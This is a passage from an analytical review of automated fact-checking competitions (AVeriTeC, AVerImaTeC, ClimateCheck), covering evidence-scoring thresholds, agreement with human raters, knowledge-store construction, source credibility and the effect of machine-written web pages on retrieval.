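The two thresholds differ more than they may seem to, because most claims have only a few reference facts. In 2025, a system had to find two facts for claims with two or three, and three facts for claims with four. In 2026, one fact was enough for claims with up to three, and two were enough for claims with four. If the scoring model split the third greenhouse answer into two facts, the system would have found two out of four, and its recall would rise to 0.5. That would still fail under the 2025 rule, which required more than 0.5.

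No threshold is obviously correct. The 2025 organisers chose 0.5 because it gave high agreement on the 100 claims that two sets of annotators had checked. Cao and colleagues say only that the 2026 value was chosen empirically. Small changes to the threshold can have a large effect on scores. In the original AVeriTeC experiments, Schlichtkrull and colleagues had ChatGPT write evidence and verdicts without searching. The same answers had a conditional accuracy of 17% with a METEOR threshold of 0.20, 10% with 0.25 and 6% with 0.30.

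### Why the winning scores do not form a trend

The winning score fell from 2024 to 2025 and rose again in 2026, but almost everything about the competitions changed in between.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | AVeriTeC | AVeriTeC | AVerImaTeC |
| Evidence score | Hungarian METEOR | Ev2R recall | Ev2R recall, with an image check |
| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Test claims | about 2,200, text only | 1,000 newer claims, text only | 352, with images |
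| Permitted models | any | openly available, on one graphics processor | any |
| Winning score | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |
| Team HUMANE | 57% | 27.07% | 54.55% |
| Team AIC CTU | 50% | 33.17% | 34.66% |

The image check in 2026 applied when reference evidence included a picture. After the text had matched, the scoring model rated the similarity of the two pictures from 0 to 10, and a score below 8 cancelled the match. The organisers also replaced the closed Gemini model used for scoring in the original AVerImaTeC paper with Google's openly available Gemma-3-27B.

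HUMANE and AIC CTU entered all three competitions, and their scores show no common trend either. HUMANE's score halved and then doubled, while AIC CTU's fell and then barely changed. The 2025 baseline, a slimmed-down version of the system with which HUMANE had scored 57% the year before, scored 20.23%. The new rules probably account for a good part of that drop, but they cannot account for all of it, because the baseline also used a much smaller language model.

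Akhtar and colleagues think the new evidence score probably contributed to a wider gap between results on numerical claims and results on claims about events and properties. In 2024, the winner scored 58% on numerical claims and 64% on claims about events and properties. In 2025, the winner scored 17% and 40%. Their explanation is plausible because a passage with the wrong number can score well on word overlap but should fail a comparison of facts. Numerical claims also made up more of the 2025 test set (38.8%, against 24.3% of the claims added in 2024), which would have lowered the overall score further.

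The restriction to openly available models may have mattered less than one would expect. When the organisers reran the 2025 winner's system with two of OpenAI's closed models, it scored 26.90% with GPT-4o and 31.76% with GPT-4o-mini, both below the original 33.17%. This is weak evidence, because nobody had adapted the system to those models. Measuring progress properly would require running the systems from all three years on the same claims with the same scoring rule.

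### When good documents have no annotation

All of these scores depend on the reference evidence, and a gap in it can change how systems rank. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which this seems to have happened. Systems received social media claims about climate change, returned five scientific abstracts for each one, and labelled each abstract as supporting the claim, refuting it or not giving enough information. Annotators had judged about 11 abstracts per claim for the 172 test claims, and the rest of the collection had no labels.

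The official retrieval score was the average of two measures. One was Recall@5, where an abstract counts as relevant if the annotators marked it as supporting or refuting the claim:

Recall@5 = relevant annotated abstracts among the five returned / all relevant annotated abstracts for the claim

An abstract that nobody judged takes up one of the five places but adds nothing to the numerator of this fraction, however good it is. Recall@5 also can't reach 1 for a claim with more than five relevant abstracts, and the test set averages about six per claim (1,015 relevant pairs over 163 claims). If a claim has eight, even a perfect system can return only five of them and scores 0.63. The best Recall@5 in the competition, 0.443, is therefore closer to the highest possible score than it appears.

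The other measure, binary preference (Bpref), is meant for incomplete annotations. If a claim has R abstracts annotated as relevant, each one the system returns adds 1 point, minus 1/R for every abstract ranked above it that annotators judged irrelevant. The total is then divided by R. Unjudged abstracts cause no deduction, which helps when a system returns a long list. But when there are only five places, unjudged abstracts still fill places that could have gone to abstracts judged relevant, so a system that returned five excellent but unjudged abstracts would score 0 on both measures.

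One team, ytsoneva, came close to this situation. On average, more than four of its five abstracts had no annotation, and it came last by a wide margin. Abu Ahmad and colleagues adapted Ev2R to examine such cases. They compared each unannotated abstract with every annotated one for the same claim and kept the best match. They then averaged the F1 score for that match with the classifier's probability for the matched abstract's label. Each claim received the score of its best unannotated abstract, and each system's score was the average over its claims.

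| System | Official retrieval score | Adapted Ev2R score | Unannotated abstracts per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClimateSense | 0.466 | 0.559 | 1.77 |
| berkbubus | 0.441 | 0.554 | 1.67 |
| Baseline | 0.431 | 0.606 | 1.92 |
| DFKI-IML | 0.377 | 0.568 | 1.97 |
| gardlz | 0.340 | 0.585 | 2.16 |
| ytsoneva | 0.105 | 0.672 | 4.06 |

The order is nearly reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.77 between the two scores, and the last-placed team comes first. Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ytsoneva's evidence was of reasonable quality and scored poorly on the official measures almost entirely because it included abstracts that nobody had judged. They also suggest that systems tuned to the annotated abstracts may be learning the biases of the annotation process.

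The first conclusion is plausible, but the adapted score probably overstates ytsoneva's performance. It uses only the best unannotated abstract for each claim, so a system with four of them has more chances of a high score than a system with two. If each abstract had a 50% chance of being good, at least one would be good 75% of the time with two abstracts and 94% of the time with four. Consistent with this, the adapted score rises with the number of unannotated abstracts (a rank correlation of 0.83, though for only six systems). The score also ignores the annotated abstracts, which made up most of what the higher-ranked systems returned. It is good evidence that the official ranking undervalued ytsoneva's search, but not that ytsoneva had the best one.

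## Whether the scores agree with human judgement of the evidence

An evidence score is a cheap substitute for asking people how good the evidence is. The organisers of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions tested it by having people rate a sample of the retrieved evidence and comparing their ratings with the automatic scores. In 2024, the ratings and scores were almost unrelated. The scoring method introduced in 2025 agrees more closely with human ratings, but it is still poor at predicting what a person would think of the evidence for any one claim.

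### The three evaluations

In 2024, Schlichtkrull and colleagues recruited raters from among the competitors. Thirteen teams each rated 30 sets of evidence, five of which the organisers had already labelled as a check on quality. The raters first threw out evidence that was empty, unintelligible or completely irrelevant, about 12% of the total. For the rest, they decided which verdict the evidence pointed to and rated it from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including coverage (how much of the reference evidence it contained) and relevance (how well it bore on the claim). Excluding the check examples, this produced 278 ratings.

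Akhtar and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with six of the seven teams and two volunteers, who produced 198 usable ratings. In 2026, Cao and colleagues instead took 25 evidence sets from each of five teams and had two teams rate each set independently, for 250 ratings. This let them check how well the raters agreed.

| Compared with a human rating | Coverage: correlation | Coverage: same half | Relevance: correlation | Relevance: same half |
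|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 2024 | 0.005 | 50% | 0.008 | 50% |
| Ev2R recall, 2025 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.24 | 58% |
| Ev2R recall with image check, 2026 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.32 | 60% |
| A second human rater, 2026 | 0.50 | 67% | 0.53 | 68% |

The "same half" columns translate the correlations into decisions. Suppose someone sorts the evidence sets into a better half and a worse half, once by automatic score and once by human rating. If both are normally distributed, the share of sets that land in the same half both times is:

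same half = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π

For a correlation of 0.40, the arcsine is 0.41 radians. Dividing by π gives 0.13, and adding 0.5 gives 63%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These percentages are approximate because real ratings on a five-point scale are not normally distributed, but a score with a correlation of 0.40 is clearly a weak guide to a single claim. Even the second human rater would agree with the first on only about two sets in three.

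The samples are small, so the drop in the coverage correlation from 0.40 in 2025 to 0.31 in 2026 could easily be chance. The rough 95% range is 0.28 to 0.52 for 2025 and, counting 125 independent evidence sets, 0.14 to 0.46 for 2026. The improvement over 2024 is much harder to explain by chance, because the range for that year is −0.11 to 0.12.

Differences in sampling also affect the comparison. Cao and colleagues chose evidence sets with automatic scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. This tends to raise a correlation, because very good and very bad evidence is easier to tell apart than two middling sets. In 2024 and 2025, the raters discarded the worst evidence before rating the rest. This probably lowered the correlation, because it removed cases where the automatic score was correctly near zero for irrelevant evidence.

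### Bad evidence with high scores

In 2024, Schlichtkrull and colleagues published several examples of evidence with high word-overlap scores. In one, mentioned earlier, the evidence contradicted the reference. The claim was that a newly qualified teacher in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018, which implies a rise of about 2%. In the reference evidence, the figures are £21,588 and £23,720, a rise of about 10%. One system's evidence had nearly the same questions as the annotator's, but gave the claim's own two figures as the answers.

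The human rater gave this evidence 5 out of 5 for coverage, so the rating agreed with the score and both were wrong, although the organisers present this as a case where the two diverge. The rater may have seen matching questions and plausible salaries and not compared the numbers.

Another example was the claim that new rules in Britain's Highway Code tell drivers to leave five feet when overtaking cyclists. The system asked two questions and reported that it could find no answer to either. The rater gave this the lowest mark for coverage, which is clearly right, but the highest mark for relevance, although the evidence contained no information. For a claim about a tweet by the Indian journalist Ravish Kumar, the annotator and the system both recorded "No answer could be found" twice. Word-overlap scoring counts these as a match, so failed searches can raise the score.

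Akhtar and colleagues reprint these examples in their report on the 2025 competition. The examples date from 2024, so they are evidence against scoring by word overlap but don't show how Ev2R handles contradictory figures.

The zero correlation in 2024 seems to be due largely to the step that pairs up questions and answers, not just to word overlap. When Akhtar and colleagues validated Ev2R, they also tested ordinary METEOR on the same 278 ratings, comparing the two bodies of evidence as whole texts. It correlated with coverage at 0.23, against 0.005 for the Hungarian version that the competition used. The pairing step probably lowers the correlation because it rewards systems for submitting many pairs, regardless of how readers judge them.

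### Ev2R's own validation

The 278 ratings from 2024 were also the main test of Ev2R against human judgement before the competitions adopted it. Besides measuring coverage and relevance, Akhtar and colleagues tested whether a method's score predicted that a rater would reach the same verdict from the retrieved evidence as from the reference evidence.

| Scoring method | Coverage | Relevance | Same verdict |
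|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian METEOR | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Ordinary METEOR | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o without reference evidence | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Ev2R recall, GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Ev2R recall, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Ev2R's verdict-based part | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Full Ev2R, GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Ev2R recall with GPT-4o is clearly better than the method it replaced. Its correlation with human ratings of coverage was also higher on new data, at 0.40 in the 2025 evaluation compared with 0.34 here. Testing on new data matters because a method can do well on the ratings its designers used to compare alternatives but worse on others.

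Surprisingly, the verdict-based classifier predicts the coverage ratings as well as GPT-4o does, even though it never reads the reference evidence and GPT-4o compares the two sets of evidence fact by fact. This may be because raters marked coverage partly on a general impression of quality, or because a system that finds evidence pointing to the right verdict has usually found much of what the annotator found.

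On the "same verdict" measure, the classifier is well ahead of recall, 0.49 to 0.31, partly because Akhtar and colleagues trained it to predict verdicts. The competitions dropped the classifier from the score. This is defensible, because conditional accuracy already checks the system's verdict separately and the classifier can be right for superficial reasons. But recall, the part they kept, does worse on these ratings of whether the evidence leads a reader to the right conclusion, which is arguably what matters most.

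The version without reference evidence has GPT-4o split the claim into facts and count how many of them the retrieved evidence supports or contradicts. It is worse than recall at predicting coverage but about equal at predicting relevance. Reference evidence is expensive to produce, and here it did not help predict how useful raters found the retrieved evidence.

The recall results do not fit well with Akhtar and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of scoring model has only a limited effect on overall performance. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, recall has the highest correlation with relevance in the table but correlates negatively with reaching the right verdict. Organisers who change the scoring model, as they did in 2026, should therefore repeat the comparison with human ratings. Abu Ahmad and colleagues, who adapted Ev2R for claims with several reference abstracts, justify choosing it by its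 "good correlation with human judgments". Its correlation is better than METEOR's, but 0.3 to 0.4 is low for a score that decides whether a correct verdict counts.

### Text-only evidence in 2026

In 2026, the automatic score's agreement with human ratings varied widely between teams, which the average does not show. For coverage, the correlation was 0.58 on evidence from the team REVEAL but only 0.06 on evidence from HUMANE, the winning team.

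Cao and colleagues attribute the low figure to missing images. HUMANE submitted only text, while the reference evidence sometimes included the picture from the claim. The scoring method cancels a match if the picture is missing. Human raters had instructions to lower the coverage rating in such cases too, but often considered the picture unnecessary. Their view seems more sensible than the rule, because anyone checking a claim already has its picture and may need only a text explaining where it was taken.

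The ratings hardly support the organisers' further suggestion that text-only evidence is inherently ambiguous to rate. They base this on lower agreement between the human raters about HUMANE's evidence, but the rank correlation between raters was only slightly lower, at 0.48 for HUMANE against 0.50 overall. Pearson's correlation, which uses the ratings themselves instead of their order, was higher for HUMANE, at 0.66 against 0.52. People could tell HUMANE's better evidence from its worse evidence about as well as they could for other teams, but the automatic score could not distinguish them.

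Chance may account for some of the gap, because each team has only 25 evidence sets and the rough 95% ranges overlap (−0.34 to 0.44 for HUMANE and 0.23 to 0.79 for REVEAL). Excluding HUMANE's evidence raises the overall correlation from 0.31 to 0.37, still well below the 0.50 between human raters, so the image problem is not the main reason the overall correlation is low.

The original AVerImaTeC paper had earlier tested the scoring method by comparing two sets of evidence that people had written for the same claim, and found higher agreement. Evidence from software varies more in quality and format, so that result was a weak guarantee that the method would work on it.

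### How much of the disagreement comes from the raters

No score can agree perfectly with inconsistent ratings. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) calculates the highest correlation a score can reach as the square root of the ratings' reliability. If two people's ratings correlate at 0.50, a score that perfectly captured what the ratings have in common would correlate with each person's ratings at √0.50, or about 0.71.

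A good automatic score could therefore exceed the human figure of 0.50, because it would not add a second person's quirks. By the same formula, dividing the observed 0.31 in 2026 by the limit of 0.71 gives about 0.44, an estimate of how well the score would match a perfectly consistent version of the same human judgement. This is still far from 1, so noisy ratings explain only part of the shortfall.

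People seem to agree more about which verdict the evidence supports than about how complete the evidence is. In the 2024 evaluation, Fleiss's kappa was 0.727 for the verdicts raters drew from the evidence. This somewhat supports scoring evidence by the verdict it leads to, as Ev2R's classifier does.

A model's scores can also differ from human ratings when the raters are consistent with one another. Narayanan had a language model score 1,600 summaries of news articles and compared its scores with two panels' ratings. The scores correlated at 0.55 with the average rating of three experts and at 0.04 with that of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the rest of the panel, so the crowdworkers were consistently valuing something different rather than answering at random. Larger models' scores came closer to the experts' ratings but no closer to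 the crowdworkers'. Narayanan could not identify the cause, and the experts had seen one another's ratings before settling on their own.

The raters in the fact-checking evaluations were unusual too, because nearly all belonged to teams that had just spent months building systems to do well on the benchmark. They knew the task thoroughly, but they may have absorbed the benchmark's standard for good evidence, which would make their ratings agree with the score more than other people's would. They were also rating rivals. Deliberate marking down seems unlikely to explain much, but ratings from professional fact-checkers or ordinary readers would have provided a more convincing test.

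The definition of coverage also limits what the correlation of 0.40 shows. Coverage is how much of one annotator's evidence the system found, which is almost exactly what Ev2R recall estimates, so it is the criterion that suits the score best. On relevance, which is closer to what a user cares about, the 2025 correlation was only 0.24.

In 2025, raters gave 79% of the evidence sets a 4 or 5 for relevance, but only 38% a 4 or 5 for coverage. Much of the evidence was useful without resembling the reference, so a benchmark that requires coverage will reject a good deal of evidence that people consider helpful. The high relevance ratings also make a strong correlation with the benchmark scores harder to achieve, because there is less variation to predict.

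### Scoring models in neighbouring tasks

Language models can match human graders closely when the task is clearer. *ListQA* (2026) tests factual questions whose answers are lists. Human graders and a scoring model each marked 3,313 list items as correct or incorrect and agreed on 92.8% of them. The resulting F1 scores for whole answers correlated at 0.965. This task is clearer than judging evidence because a list item is usually either right or wrong, while a passage of evidence can cover half of a fact or make the same point with another statistic.

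*AuthTrace* (2026) is closer to fact-checking, since systems have to assemble evidence from the works of a single author. Its scoring models correlated at 0.76 to 0.78 with a human annotator who graded the answers from 0 to 3. In two samples of the main model's decisions about individual pieces of evidence, the annotator accepted 91.2% and 88.4%. Those percentages are probably somewhat too high, because the annotator was approving or rejecting decisions that the model had already made. The study used only one annotator, so it is unknown whether a second person would have agreed.

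*RECITE* (2026) tests systems that use written evidence to revise the eligibility criteria for clinical trials. Ten experts and GPT-4o rated a sample of the revisions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.694 on a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. This was within the range of the experts' agreement with each other (0.531 to 0.823). When the question was only whether a revision met the threshold for being acceptable, kappa fell to 0.292.

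The two figures are not directly comparable, because the yes-or-no version gives no credit for being close. But fact-checking competitions also use thresholds to turn a graded score into a pass or fail. The human evaluations compared ratings with the graded scores, so they do not measure how often people would agree with the pass-or-fail decision.

### Rankings and single claims

The organisers' main reply to the low correlations is that the scores still rank the systems in roughly the right order. This is largely true of the two recent competitions. The rank correlation between a team's leaderboard place and the average coverage rating for its evidence is about 0.93 for the seven teams in 2025 and 0.90 for the five teams evaluated in 2026.

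It is much less true of 2024, although Schlichtkrull and colleagues reported "only minor shifts in their order". Across 21 teams, the rank correlation was about 0.52. Some differences are legitimate because the leaderboard depends on verdicts as well as evidence, but HUMANE's drop from second on the leaderboard to a tie for fifteenth on coverage is more than a minor shift. The last-placed team, Factors, came sixth on coverage. Each team's average rests on about 13 ratings, so it could easily be off by 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Removing irrelevant evidence before rating may also have made the weakest systems look better.

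One team's results suggest that the new scoring method improved the rankings. AIC CTU placed third in 2024 and first in 2025 without a major change to its system. In *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, the team attributes part of that rise to the new method and proposes rescoring the 2024 entries to see what raises a score under it. The human ratings support this reading, since AIC CTU's evidence was already tied with the winner's for the highest coverage rating in 2024, at 4.1 out of 5.

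A ranking can be right even when many of the scores behind it are wrong, because random errors cancel out over many claims. Suppose an evidence check is right about 63% of claims and wrong about 37%, whether the evidence is good or bad. System A finds good evidence for 70% of claims and system B for 40%. A will pass the check on 55% of claims (0.70 × 0.63 + 0.30 × 0.37) and B on 47% (0.40 × 0.63 + 0.60 × 0.37). Over 1,000 claims, A will almost certainly rank higher.

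The comparison is less reliable when the true figures are close. If they were 60% and 50%, the expected gap would shrink to 2.6 points, and A would come out ahead about 88% of the time with 1,000 claims and about 75% with the 352 claims of the 2026 test.

Averaging also does not remove errors that always favour the same kind of system. In 2026, ADA-AGGR scored 0.54 and AIC CTU 0.35, but the raters gave AIC CTU's evidence the higher coverage rating, 3.84 against 3.50. The organisers chose the rated evidence by its automatic scores, so these averages may not be typical of either system. Format may also have contributed, because AIC CTU submitted its evidence as questions and answers, while the reference evidence consisted of statements. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026) reports that having the model write statements instead raised the evidence score by about 2%. That effect is small compared with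 the gap between the two systems' scores, but it would shift the score in the same direction on every claim.

Benchmark organisers can use the current scores to separate strong systems from weak ones, but not to rank systems whose scores are close. To rank those, they could have people rate the top few systems on the same claims.

These scores are much less useful to someone checking a single claim. Even the leaderboard percentage is hard to interpret, because errors in the evidence check narrow the differences between systems' scores, as they did for systems A and B. The user also cannot calculate Ev2R recall for a new claim, because it has no reference evidence. A score that needs only the claim and the retrieved evidence could be calculated, but the GPT-4o version that Akhtar and colleagues tested had a correlation of only 0.29 with relevance ratings. By the same conversion as before,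 it would correctly place the user's evidence in the top or bottom half for relevance about 59% of the time.

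## How the choice of documents to search changes the result

A fact-checker can only find evidence that is in the documents it searches. FEVER systems search a copy of Wikipedia. Most AVeriTeC and AVerImaTeC systems search a knowledge store, while somebody checking a new claim has to search the live web. A score from one of these settings is a poor guide to performance in another, because evidence is much easier to find in some than in others.

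### An encyclopedia, a knowledge store and the live web

In a closed encyclopedia, the evidence is always there, because annotators took it from the same pages that the systems search, but the amount of other text makes it hard to find. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with 128 claims from FEVER and its successor, FEVER 2.0. They first searched two stores of about 50 passages each, containing only sentences that annotators had marked. A single search combining keywords and embeddings gave the verdict model complete evidence for 127 of the 128 claims. When they ran the same search on the full copy of Wikipedia, with 5.4 million pages cut into 20.8 million passages, the model received complete evidence for 109.

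The choice of search method had made little difference to the verdicts in the tiny stores, but keyword search alone reached only 86 in the full copy. A benchmark with a small or favourable collection can therefore hide a real difference between search methods. The system was also 17 to 29 points less accurate with the full collections, including on AVeriTeC claims.

| | Closed encyclopedia | Knowledge store | Live web |
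|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | One collection for all claims | Several hundred or more web pages per claim | Whatever the search engine returns |
| Who picks them | The benchmark's designers | The organisers, partly with the annotators' answers | The system, through its own queries |
| Reference evidence | Always present | Added on purpose, but often unreadable | May have moved or disappeared |
| Repeatable later | Yes | Yes | Only roughly |
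| Need to judge sources | Little | High | High |

### How organisers build a knowledge store

The AVeriTeC stores come from Google searches that the organisers run separately for each claim. Akhtar and colleagues describe the procedure for the 2025 test set, which closely follows the one from 2024:

1. GPT-3.5 writes queries from the claim. Some are questions about it, some ask for background on the people and places it mentions, and some ask where it came from (a satire site, for instance). The names in the claim also serve as queries.
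2. The organisers add queries that draw on the annotators' work. They search for the annotators' questions and answers, both word for word and rephrased. They also search for a paragraph from the reference page, and for questions that GPT-3.5 writes to bring up that page's address.
3. Distractor queries bring in plausible but irrelevant pages. They swap a name in the claim for a similar one, or ask about other events involving the same people.
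4. The organisers collect every link on the first page of results, restricting the search to pages older than the claim.
5. They add the reference pages themselves, remove duplicates and shuffle the list.
6. A program extracts the text from each page.

The 2025 test set has an average of 1,019 web addresses per claim, 593 of them with usable text. Those pages total about 2.5 million tokens per claim, so a system still has to search them well.

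The second step makes the store much easier to search than the web. Seven of the 13 kinds of query depend on the annotators' questions, answers or pages. For the greenhouse claim, one such query would be the recorded answer that US emissions were 6,472.3 million metric tons in 2017. Searching for that figure should bring up the right page, but someone would need to know the answer already to write the query.

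The 20-claim test mentioned earlier gives an idea of how much this helps, because Akhtar and colleagues also ran the full list of queries on the same claims:

| Queries | Claims with complete evidence |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 6 of 20 |
| Machine-written questions | 9 of 20 |
| The annotators' questions | 16 of 20 |
| The full list used to build the store | 19 of 20 |

Adding the reference pages then supplies the evidence for the last claim. With only 20 claims, the difference between 6 and 9 could easily be chance, but the difference between 6 and 19 is too large for that. The rough 95% ranges are 15–52% for 6 claims and 76–99% for 19, which don't overlap.

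AIC CTU won in 2025 by searching the store with the unmodified claim, but the organisers had already asked the questions when they built the store. Akhtar and colleagues are therefore right to reject the conclusion that a fact-checker doesn't need to work out what to ask.

The store also contains the results of searches done before timing starts. At ten links per results page, collecting 1,019 different addresses takes at least 102 searches. The one-minute limit in 2025 excluded these searches and the time teams spent indexing the documents. AIC CTU's average of 54 seconds per claim therefore doesn't measure how long a user would wait for a verdict on a new claim.

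Despite these advantages, some teams did well with live search. Three of the teams that described their 2024 systems used Google instead of the store. They came 5th, 7th and 15th out of 21, with scores of 48%, 42% and 18%. Papelo, which came fifth, may simply have had a better system than most, but the stores also have weaknesses.

### What goes missing from the stores

A store can include a page's address without its text. In *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web*, which describes Papelo's system, Malon (2024) found that 297 of the 500 development claims had at least one reference page with no extracted text. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call the extraction program a significant weakness. It had trouble with PDFs and videos, and some sites block automated visitors or require a login. Cao and colleagues report that it sometimes returned only menus and cookie notices. Such a page can count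 as having text, so the figure of 593 usable pages per claim is probably too high.

Pavlíček and colleagues found a similar gap in a sample of 100 AVeriTeC claims, 99 of which cited a web page. The store contained every cited page for only 39 of those 99 claims, and none of the cited pages for 33. The 39% is close to Malon's finding that 41% of development claims had no empty reference page. Failed text extraction therefore probably explains most of the gap, though the two samples come from different parts of the dataset.

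Pavlíček and colleagues then searched these stores with the same combined search they had used on Wikipedia. For 9 claims, all the cited pages appeared among the 40 candidates, and for 6, passages from all of them reached the verdict model. This apparently much worse result is not comparable with the Wikipedia one, because the web count requires every page that the annotator cited, although another page may well contain the same fact. The count does show that a system working from these stores seldom retrieves everything the annotators read. Some low evidence scores will result from failures of text extraction, which better searching could not fix.

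HUMANE, the winning team in 2026, re-extracted the AVerImaTeC pages with a tool that runs a real web browser. This gave it 24.4% more text for checking the wording of claims and 15.7% more for checking the pictures. It is hard to tell how much the extra text contributed to the win, because ADA-AGGR used the document store as supplied and scored on only three fewer of the 352 claims, while AIC CTU added its own pages and finished far behind both. The three teams also used different language models.

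The size of the retrieved pieces also matters. In *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) compared retrieving ten sentences with retrieving ten whole documents from the same stores. Evidence recall was 0.374 for sentences and 0.522 for documents. Some improvement was to be expected, because a document contains more facts than a sentence and recall does not penalise extra text. But recall was still 0.487 after a language model cut each document to one paragraph, which suggests that the documents themselves were better choices.

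### Fixed stores or live search

The main arguments for a fixed store are that it lowers costs, which is why the organisers introduced it, and that it makes experiments repeatable. By the estimate above, a store for 1,000 claims takes more than 100,000 searches, but the organisers pay for them only once. Every team can then test any number of search methods on the same pages. Of the 16 teams that described their 2024 systems, 13 used the store.

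Live search results also change over time. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026) point out in *MEDIAREF* that search engines alter their rankings and that pages disappear. If a system that uses live search scores higher this year than last year, the cause may be a change in the search engine rather than in the system.

The best argument for live search is that it allows other ways of checking a claim. Each store is built around one annotator's questions, so in the South African alcohol example, a store built around the country's rank may have nothing on consumption per person. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Cao and colleagues argue that their store reduces it because they also searched with variations on the annotators' questions. That probably helps less than they suggest, since rewording a question tends to find other pages with the same answer rather than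 a different way to check the claim.

Live search also recovers some of the missing text, because a search engine usually shows a short extract even from pages that block scrapers. Malon's system had a conditional accuracy of 46.5% on 200 development claims using these extracts alone, and 49.5% when it could also read the pages.

A live system can also follow up on what it finds. Malon's system reads the answer to its first question before writing the next one. When it had to write all its questions at the start, conditional accuracy dropped to 34%. A system that searches a store can follow up too, but only if the organisers happened to collect pages that answer the follow-up question.

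A document store could give repeatable results without being built from the annotators' answers. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*. They turned 3,180 claims into yes-or-no questions, searched Google for each one during a single week in September 2024, and archived the first ten results. Other researchers can reuse those pages, which are the ones an ordinary user would have found. For a test of fact-checking, such a collection would also need a date limit to keep out later fact-checks. Scores would very likely be lower than with the current stores, but they would better indicate how a system does on a claim nobody has researched.

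### Whether systems weigh their sources

The stores mix very different kinds of sources. The most common sites in the 2025 store include the US National Library of Medicine, Reddit, ScienceDirect, Wikipedia, the BBC, the New York Times and CNN. In 2024, the question-and-answer site Quora was the third most common, ahead of the New York Times. Keyword and embedding searches rank a passage by how well it matches the query, so a Reddit comment that repeats the claim can easily rank above a research paper that refutes it.

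*Attacks by Content* (2025) says that automated fact-checking has traditionally not assessed its sources, whereas human experts following good practice give evidence that a source is reliable and explain disagreements to their readers. According to Nichols and colleagues, automated systems often take what they retrieve at face value, or treat a high search rank as a sign of credibility.

Some systems tell the language model where a passage comes from. When Malon removed the page title, site name and date, verdict accuracy fell from 75% to 70%, a net difference of ten claims out of 200. The title or date may have mattered more than the site name.

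Source quality matters most when the retrieved pages disagree. Ge and colleagues had GPT-4 sort their archived pages into those supporting and those refuting each claim, and found pages on both sides for 611 of the 3,180 claims, or 19%. Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of the 611. For example, a search on the claim that the footballer Paul Pogba quit the French national team over President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism returned a BBC article and one from Iran's Mehr News Agency that contradicted each other.

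People are not necessarily good at deciding which source to believe. The annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. Ge and colleagues compared their ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a US organisation that rates news outlets. It had flagged 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, and the annotators had considered about 70% of these flagged sources trustworthy. The expert ratings are also limited, because a system that excluded every flagged outlet would still have kept most of the misleading sources.

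Ge and colleagues tried using source information at three points. A system can drop documents from unreliable outlets before ranking, or give the verdict model a description of each source along with the passage. It can also include credibility in the ranking:

ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

Here β sets how much a source's credibility counts. A relevant passage from a poor source still ranks high when β is low, but a high value may cause the system to rank a respected newspaper's article first even if it barely touches on the claim. Ge and colleagues report that using source information improves verdicts on claims with conflicting evidence.

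Such a system needs information about outlets that nobody has rated, and language models are not yet good at producing it. Nichols and colleagues collected 21,921 documents about 200 outlets and had eight models write a background check on each outlet, covering topics such as ownership, bias and past errors. The models' checks contained only 24% to 30% of the facts in those written by Media Bias/Fact Check's volunteers. Access to the documents raised this share by at most about 3 percentage points, even though the collection included pages the volunteers had cited. Recall is low partly because writers choose different facts to mention, as with evidence for claims. But a check that omits an outlet's owner or its record of false stories is not much help in deciding whether to trust the outlet.

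### When unreliable pages enter the evidence

The knowledge stores contain pages from before each claim was made, and even the 2025 test claims date from 2024. A system searching now will encounter more machine-written text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources AI search engines cite, refers to a count by the company NewsGuard of 2,089 news websites with undisclosed AI-generated content. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) looks at a related weakness, which is how public posts become sources for AI search.

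In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated what happens as machine-written pages accumulate. They took 1,000 general questions, collected ten Google results for each, and added machine-written pages one at a time until these made up two thirds of the collection. In the first experiment, a language model combined the original results into new articles, with keywords chosen to help them rank well. In the second, it wrote articles without the originals and replaced correct names and figures with plausible false ones.

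| With two thirds of pages machine-written | Share of the top ten results | Accuracy of answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Combined articles, keyword search | 81% | 68% → 68% |
| Combined articles, language-model ranking | 80% | 68% → 70% |
| Misleading articles, keyword search | 19% | 68% → 66% |
| Misleading articles, language-model ranking | 0.1% | 68% → 68% |

The combined articles dominated the search results without making the answers worse. This is not very surprising, because 67% of them contained the correct answer, compared with 52% of the original pages. Yu and colleagues are more concerned about the loss of diversity, which is a serious problem for fact-checking. Ten articles that a model has compiled from the same few pages can look like ten independent confirmations. A verdict model may therefore receive an error from one of those pages several times, with no sign that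 it comes from a single source.

The second experiment probably understates the danger of misleading pages. These pages got 19% of the top places in keyword search, compared with the 67% that random selection would have given them. But they lacked the keywords from the original pages that had helped the combined articles rank so well. Someone trying to mislead a fact-checker could add such keywords to false articles, which the simulation did not test. The simulation also used general questions. Contested claims may be harder for a language model to screen, since the misleading page and the reliable one can both sound reasonable.

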